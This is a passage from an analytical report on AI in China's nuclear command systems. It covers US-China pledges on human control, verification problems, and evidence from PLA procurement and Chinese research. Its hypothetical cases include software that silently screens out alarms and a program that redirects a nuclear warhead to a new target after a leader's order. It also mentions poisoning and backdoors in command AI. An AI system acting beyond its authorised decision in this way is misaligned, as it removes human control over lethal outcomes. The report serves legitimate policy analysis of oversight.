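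Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two governments described the outcome differently. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this.

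Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, since an officer who clicks "confirm" without reading the screen is involved but does not control the decision. The Chinese wording is stronger, but it applies to AI in general and does not specify what control requires. Both versions cover far more than the Lima sentence, which makes them harder to apply. On 23 November, Noude wrote that there had still been no official talks following the 2024 agreement on nuclear decisions.

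### Declarations China has not joined

In a 2022 working paper on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and advice, but the three governments did not list the actions they considered critical. China was not a party to the paper.

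China has also not endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action from one of the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The blueprint includes a point on "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions, and France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States have endorsed it.

China has also not endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on military AI of 2023, but this reveals little about its nuclear position. Washington left out a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons because some countries without nuclear weapons objected. Their officials feared that it would seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a human made the decision.

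Su and colleagues do not report an official Chinese reason for staying out of these texts. Qi writes that China wants broadly accepted rules under the United Nations, which would explain some reluctance to sign documents that Washington and its allies drafted. Another possible explanation is that vaguer language leaves the PLA more freedom. Beijing probably does not object to the principle itself, since Xi accepted it in Lima.

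### Testing the pledge on three cases

Su and colleagues found that states often don't make clear which of two things they mean by "human control". It can mean that a machine acts only after a person approves, with the human "in the loop", or that it acts unless a person stops it, with the human "on the loop".

Diplomats have worked out a more detailed standard in talks on conventional autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN report, states wanted operators to have enough information about the weapon and the situation, and to be able to use their judgement, limit the targets and interrupt the system. These requirements are also useful for examining nuclear command. The following three cases are hypothetical.

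Suppose an AI program filters alarms by examining 1,000 suspicious events and showing officers ten of them. The officers and leaders decide what to do about those ten, but the program has already screened out the other 990. If one of the 990 is a real attack, no human gets to decide how to respond. If the program wrongly flags a harmless event, the leaders do decide, but without the rejected readings that might have made them suspicious, so they lack the information that the UN standard calls for.

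**AI ranks options.** A program gives the leader five ways to retaliate, ranked from best to worst. The leader can choose any of them, but the list doesn't include waiting. The leader has more control than in the first case because they can ask what is missing, though under extreme stress they may not think to ask. An easy safeguard would be for staff to write down their own options before they see the program's.

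**AI changes the target after the order.** In this scenario, a leader orders a nuclear strike on a missile base. After launch, the software classifies the missiles as gone and redirects the warhead to a command post near a city. The leader decided to use a nuclear weapon, but the program selected the final target, and nobody can normally recall a ballistic missile. A glide vehicle that changes course to avoid an interceptor is different because it still hits the target the leader chose.

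| Wording | AI filters alarms | AI ranks options | AI retargets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "decision to use" nuclear weapons (Xi and Biden, 2024) | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear; allowed if the decision ends with the order |
| "Relevant weapon systems" (China, 2021 and 2025) | Probably allowed, since a warning program is not a weapon | Probably allowed | Needs human control, if the missile counts as relevant |
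| Actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision (France, UK and US, 2022) | Needs human control, if critical | Needs human control, if critical | Needs human control, if critical |

China's older, vaguer phrase covers retargeting better than the Lima sentence does, because a missile is clearly a weapon system. Neither does much to address the first two cases. The Western wording could cover all three cases, but each government decides for itself what counts as critical.

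Qi sees the same gap, writing that AI is "embedded" at many points where people and machines work together, so the hardest problem goes beyond "controlling the button". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, also want governments to consider more than the final decision. Su and colleagues quote their view that without benchmarks and a governance framework, such commitments are "little more than an illusion of safety".

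That is a little too harsh, because the Lima sentence does rule out a program that decides by itself to start a nuclear war. But if AI Frontiers is right that leaders would never delegate this decision, Xi and Biden promised not to do something neither wanted to do. They left open the uses of AI their armed forces are much more likely to want.

### How could the two governments close the gap?

A ban on all AI in NC3 would be the simplest solution, but Sun calls this "unrealistic" and thinks both sides should also consider AI's benefits. They would first have to agree on what NC3 covers. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to the software in command systems, while the American term is much broader.

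Since 2019, Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts to discuss AI and security. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came out of these meetings. Each country's team wrote its own definitions so that readers could see where they differed. The two teams were still adding terms in January 2026.

Sun suggests breaking nuclear systems and crises into steps, assessing the risk at each step and agreeing on red lines. This is the most direct way to deal with AI that filters alarms or ranks options. But each side would have to reveal something about how its system works, and Sun expects little transparency in the near term.

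In 2025 Su and colleagues, who work with SIPRI, proposed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, along with hotlines for AI incidents and declarations by each state about how it uses AI in its nuclear forces. The ban might have to apply to every platform that can carry nuclear weapons, so that governments couldn't avoid it by calling a system conventional. A ban that broad would help with the retargeting case, but it could also cover China's DF-26 missile, including conventional versions that might one day use AI to pick a ship out of a fleet, so the PLA would probably object.

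Jiang proposes a narrower ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons. China and the United States would start by keeping them out of disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Jiang also wants the two countries to consider promising not to hack or poison AI in each other's NC3. That would address a danger that Chinese authors take seriously, but intelligence agencies would have to forgo some very attractive targets. Each side would also need to know which of the other's civilian networks carry nuclear traffic, and neither is likely to disclose this.

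Qi's plan for a hotline is more modest and more practical. Officials would use it only to find out whether an AI-related anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". They would share a few facts, such as when it happened, what it affected and what they had done to contain it, and leave blame for later. The hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would be much less useful against a deliberate attack, because the attacker could lie.

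In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese author's views on what the two governments could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. It covers more than nuclear command, so it is closer to the language of the Shenzhen talks than to the Lima sentence. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal to bring other nuclear powers into the Lima agreement and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. But more signatures would not change the agreement's wording, so the three cases would remain open.

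CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* calls binding commitments between Washington and Beijing unlikely, but suggests that talks could produce minimum technical standards for decision-support systems. A standard might require a program to show its sources or always include waiting as an option. Such standards would probably do more than a treaty to address the problems with ranked options.

Some Chinese experts think a no-first-use policy addresses the underlying problem. As Jiang summarizes their view, the policy makes NC3 simpler and reduces the time pressure. This argument is convincing if a country is prepared to absorb an attack before it responds. If China adopts launch on warning, even as a form of retaliation, most of the time pressure returns.

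### What could anyone verify?

Jiang admits that these measures fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances. A hotline is the easiest to verify, because either side can call it and see who answers. Unmanned vehicles are harder to verify. Satellites can photograph a large unmanned submarine in port, but they can't show whether it carries a nuclear warhead. Inspectors would have to get close to it to find out, which navies would strongly dislike.

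The software that filters alarms is the hardest to check. In principle, inspectors could examine a program and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, they could confirm that the computer was still running the same program. But they could not rule out a different program on another computer, and China would have to let foreigners into a warning centre. The fingerprint also wouldn't show whether officers ever questioned the program's output.

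Each government could also limit its own use of AI without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers policymakers five principles for bringing AI into their nuclear enterprises, including that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. Self-imposed limits would be worthwhile because a false alarm or poisoned data would endanger China whatever the United States did. Jiang recommends that both countries review their own nuclear safeguards, build parallel systems so that one failure can't disable everything, and install kill switches. China could, for instance, keep a separate line from its radars to the CMC that bypasses the AI, which would make China safer even if the United States didn't know about it.

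## How much of this research has become working systems?

Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see inside a Chinese warning centre, so outsiders have to rely on what Chinese institutions publish, what the PLA tries to buy and what foreign intelligence agencies choose to release. Some of these sources are much better evidence of working systems than others. A defence white paper provides almost no evidence that a particular program runs on a Rocket Force computer.

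### Who produces the evidence?

The table ranks six kinds of source by how much they can reveal about working systems, from most to least. Official documents would come first if the ranking were by how much they reveal about what Chinese leaders are aiming for.

| Source | Main producers | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence assessments | US Defense Department and its intelligence agencies | That hardware exists, and sometimes how well it works |
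| Purchase notices | PLA units; institutes of state-owned companies such as the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) | That a buyer wanted a product and, for contract awards, who agreed to supply it |
| Technical papers | PLA schools such as the National University of Defence Technology; CASIC and the China Electronics Technology Group; civilian universities such as Beihang | That a method worked in a simulation or a test |
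| PLA textbooks | Academy of Military Science; National Defence University | What the PLA teaches its officers |
| Official documents | State Council; foreign and defence ministries | Declared aims and promises |
| Strategic essays | Tsinghua and Peking universities; think tanks; PLA scholars | Arguments, hopes and fears |

Intelligence agencies are the best source of evidence because they can observe hardware. The US Defense Department can be fairly confident that China has infrared warning satellites and large radars, since both are hard to hide. It is much less able to tell what software processes their data, and it seldom publishes its evidence.

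Purchase notices are better evidence of working systems than technical papers, because a paper may describe something that no military unit ever wanted to buy. Strategic essays are the weakest evidence because they are usually about what AI could do. The New York Times review of Chinese studies, for instance, is much better evidence of fear than of capability.

The author's employer also matters. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy probably know more about real warning software than researchers at a civilian university do. But even an institution with a direct nuclear role may use AI for purposes other than command. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, has published AI research on debris clouds from very fast collisions and on three-dimensional particle imaging, according to Saalman. This physics research has no obvious connection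 to warning or launch orders. She also found that much of the open Chinese discussion of AI and nuclear technology is about civil uses, such as maintaining and monitoring power plants.

### A collection of ideas

The most convenient guide to the Chinese literature on AI and nuclear command is the bibliography that Su and Yuan compiled in November 2023 for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. They translated passages from journals such as *National Defence Technology* and *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* and sorted them by the benefits, risks and remedies described.

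Some passages are bolder than anything in China's official statements. In 2020 Wu Xiaolong and two colleagues wrote in *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* that AI could improve nuclear intelligence analysis, command systems and launchers' ability to strike autonomously. They thought more autonomous launchers were technically achievable. The obstacles they listed were reliability, legal and moral objections, and whether the military would trust such a system. By contrast, another passage contains a call for nuclear states to ban AI from their nuclear command systems.

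Han Hongtao's 2022 article in *National Defence Technology* is more typical. Han surveys possible uses from early warning to missile delivery, including communication networks that repair themselves after an attack. But Han also writes that the main nuclear states had not yet openly promoted any specific use of AI in their nuclear combat systems. The passages in the bibliography do not describe a Chinese project.

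Su and Yuan thought this range of research "seems in line with" the nuclear priorities in the 2015 Defense White Paper but, like Kania, they observed only that the two matched. They also warned that open sources were scarce and that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command was mostly about China's competitors. Their collection shows which ideas were circulating by 2023 but not how common each one was, because they did not count how many articles expressed each view.

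### What did the PLA ask companies to build?

CSET's February 2026 study gets closer to actual systems by examining procurement documents that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Its researchers used keywords and an OpenAI language model to select more than 9,000 documents related to AI, which the model also translated into English. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese originals.

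The label "related to AI" covers language models and image recognition, but also virtual reality, data storage and smart manufacturing, so not all of the 9,000 requests were for AI weapons. The sample contains no classified documents. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual ones because they are sensitive, so its findings are hard to check.

CSET reported where the requests seemed to cluster rather than counting them by function, because many were vague or covered several tasks. Requests for tools to find ships and submarines were especially numerous. The PLA also showed a strong interest in decision support, in combining data from different sensors, in tracking and interfering with satellites, and in surveillance and deepfakes. Most targeting requests were about finding, locating and following targets, and only a few were about assessing damage afterwards.

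Most of the uses of AI that matter for nuclear command appear somewhere in the requests, but for general military purposes:

| Use of AI | Example of a request |
|---|---|
| Data fusion | Automatically matching intelligence from several sources by the target's location |
| Decision support | Predicting how certain kinds of international or domestic events will develop |
| Target recognition | Identifying submarines by sound; helping missiles tell targets from background clutter |
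| Anti-jamming | Algorithms to counteract an enemy's jamming |
| Warning of a missile attack | None described |

The gap in the last row may exist partly because CSET left most requests about satellites for a later paper. Those requests could include some for warning-satellite software.

CSET's published report describes no requests concerning nuclear command, but it does not say that CSET searched for any. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts the AI Frontiers claim that nuclear decision-making appears nowhere in the collection.

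One group of requests could affect a nuclear crisis indirectly. The PLA wanted programs that read news, social media and business data to forecast political tension and help planners respond. CSET thinks the United States may have to change how it signals to Beijing if Chinese leaders come to rely on such programs. If an American president gave a speech to calm a crisis but also moved bombers as a precaution, a program that gave more weight to the bombers than to the speech could report that an attack was becoming more likely.

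Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, many called for a finished product within three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. CSET reasonably interprets this as experimentation, and it could not tell whether any of the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. A state careful with its nuclear weapons would surely spend longer than six months testing software for launch orders, so even a request that mentioned nuclear command would be far from a working system.

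### How do the requests compare with earlier contracts?

*Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), examined contracts already awarded by PLA units and state-owned companies. A contract is better evidence than a request because a named supplier has agreed to deliver something. According to Saalman, who draws heavily on the study, the navy ordered ocean mapping from StarTest Marine in July 2020. In August, the Academy of Military Science ordered satellite simulation software from Hunan Gaozhi Technology, and the Strategic Support Force bought a system for analysing geographical data from Beijing Uxsino Software.

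The earlier contracts cover similar subjects to the newer requests, with many involving satellites, drones and underwater sensing. But the technology has changed. One earlier contract was for software to process text in several languages, while by 2023 and 2024 the PLA was asking for large language models. None of the contracts Saalman cites was for nuclear command.

Comparing the two CSET studies can't show how fast demand grew, because one covers contract awards, including some by state-owned companies, and the other covers requests by the PLA. The older contracts are also dated, because the Strategic Support Force, one of the main buyers, no longer exists.

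### Which systems does the SIPRI survey document?

Saalman's February 2026 survey for SIPRI goes through Chinese weapons and sensors one by one and is the most detailed public list of where AI might be in use. She relies on technical, media and industry reports, which she acknowledges do not always explain what the AI does.

One documented function is finding small moving objects in video from the Jilin-1 satellite. The program that does this has a published test result, although the test probably took place on the ground.

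In the detailed chapter, Saalman writes that China's H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", such as software that combines sensor data for the crew. She does not identify a program, a test or a supplier. Yet her executive summary, under a heading about AI, lists both bombers among the systems in which China "has integrated" decision-making and situational awareness, although the H-20 is not yet in service.

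The summary similarly says that China has integrated precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26 missile, whereas the chapter says that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. Anyone who reads only the summary will think that China has put AI into several nuclear-capable weapons, but the chapter supports only the much weaker claim that AI would be useful in them. It does not describe a specific AI program in service on any Chinese missile or bomber that carries nuclear weapons. Saalman also notes that the JL-2 and JL-3, China's submarine-launched missiles, do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI.

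Saalman's survey is so broad that it carries over confusion from its sources. It credits the war-game program AlphaWar to the company DataExa, while the South China Morning Post reported that the Institute of Automation had developed it. The company and the institute may have worked together, or there may be two programs with the same name. The survey is still valuable as a list of leads, but the reliability of each entry depends on the report it cites.

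### What is holding the PLA back?

Chinese military authors are fairly frank about the obstacles. Wang and colleagues at RAND found that PLA publications from January 2024 to July 2025 describe three groups of problems: the PLA lacks data and good enough algorithms, many of its decision-makers do not understand AI well, and AI brings new weaknesses. The new weaknesses include software backdoors and "information cocoons", a Chinese term for seeing only information that fits what one already believes. A commander could end up in one if a program learned which reports the commander acted on and then showed more of the same kind.

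A shortage of data also makes software hard to test. According to one passage in Su and Yuan's collection, nobody had used data from real combat to test the models for assessing threats and assigning targets. China has not fought a major war since 1979. Another author suggested collecting training data from online war games, with help from civilian companies. A program might learn something about moving tanks from such data, but the data would be a poor guide to nuclear decisions because players take risks that a national leader would not.

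Integration is difficult partly because the PLA built many of its systems separately. A third author in the collection recalled that the army's command information systems once developed like "chimneys", side by side without a common plan. A program can't compare a radar track with a satellite alert if the two systems record time or position differently, so engineers have to fix this before AI can help. The RAND researchers found that PLA authors now treat integration as central to their plans for AI.

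The evidence on chips comes mainly from the purchase requests. CSET found that the PLA was seeking advanced chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, and that it wanted to use models, including DeepSeek's, that Chinese developers had trained on American hardware. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers were using American AI models to train defence systems. These reports suggest that military researchers still found American technology useful, though the systems they train may never reach military units. In 2023 Su and Yuan expected American export controls to hurt China in the short term but thought it could eventually overcome the chip shortage.

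A shortage of chips would probably affect some nuclear uses much more than others. A program that sorts bright spots in infrared images can be small enough to run on modest hardware. Language models used to brief commanders or simulate thousands of battles need far more computing power.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence experts described the challenges of developing and deploying military AI. These experts may exaggerate, since an engineer who wants funding has a reason to stress how much work remains. But the same kinds of problems appear in articles by different authors over several years, so they are probably real.

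The RAND team also found little in the PLA publications about the risks of escalation or of losing control of AI, which Western authors discuss routinely. This seems odd given the many Chinese warnings about AI and nuclear escalation. The most likely explanation is that different people write the two literatures. Strategists, many of them at civilian universities, worry about escalation, while the articles in the journals RAND examined focus more on making AI work in battle. If so, the people building the systems may not be reading the strategists' warnings.

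### How do readers misinterpret this literature?

Some Chinese articles that seem to describe Chinese plans are really about American ones. For example, two PLA analysts based their list of nuclear uses for AI on James Johnson's article. Another passage in Su and Yuan's collection describes Deep Green, an American programme for software that predicts an enemy's moves and generates several plans, so that the commander only has to choose one. A count of Chinese journal articles that mention "command" and "decision support" would include this article as evidence of Chinese work. It is evidence only of Chinese interest, though the author may well have wanted the PLA to copy the idea.

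Chinese scholars who write about AI and nuclear weapons do not necessarily know what the PLA is planning. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng at Tsinghua and Zhang Dongdong in Dalian have written some of the clearest Chinese arguments on the subject, but nothing in their published work shows that they have seen Rocket Force plans. A few civilian scholars advise the government and may know more, but they would not be free to publish it, so their articles would look much like everyone else's. Someone who teaches at a PLA university may also have no access to nuclear command systems.

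The hardest mistake to avoid is treating silence as evidence. How much silence reveals depends on how likely a project would be to leave a public trace if it existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the PLA is developing AI for nuclear command, and that such a project would have only a 5% chance of appearing in public purchase requests. If the analyst finds nothing, the probability that the project exists becomes:

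(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

The search has barely changed the probability that the project exists. By contrast, if a project had an 80% chance of appearing in the search, as software for recognising ships might, finding nothing would reduce the probability that it exists from 50% to about 17%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between the two cases.

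The 5% figure may be too low, because the PLA advertises some very sensitive needs. CSET was surprised to find explicit requests about satellite warfare, offensive cyber operations and deepfakes. But CSET thinks the PLA publishes such requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. For nuclear command software, it could go to the state-owned companies and military institutes that already have the necessary clearances. Even if the chance of a public trace were 20%, finding nothing would only lower the analyst's estimate from 50% to about 44%.
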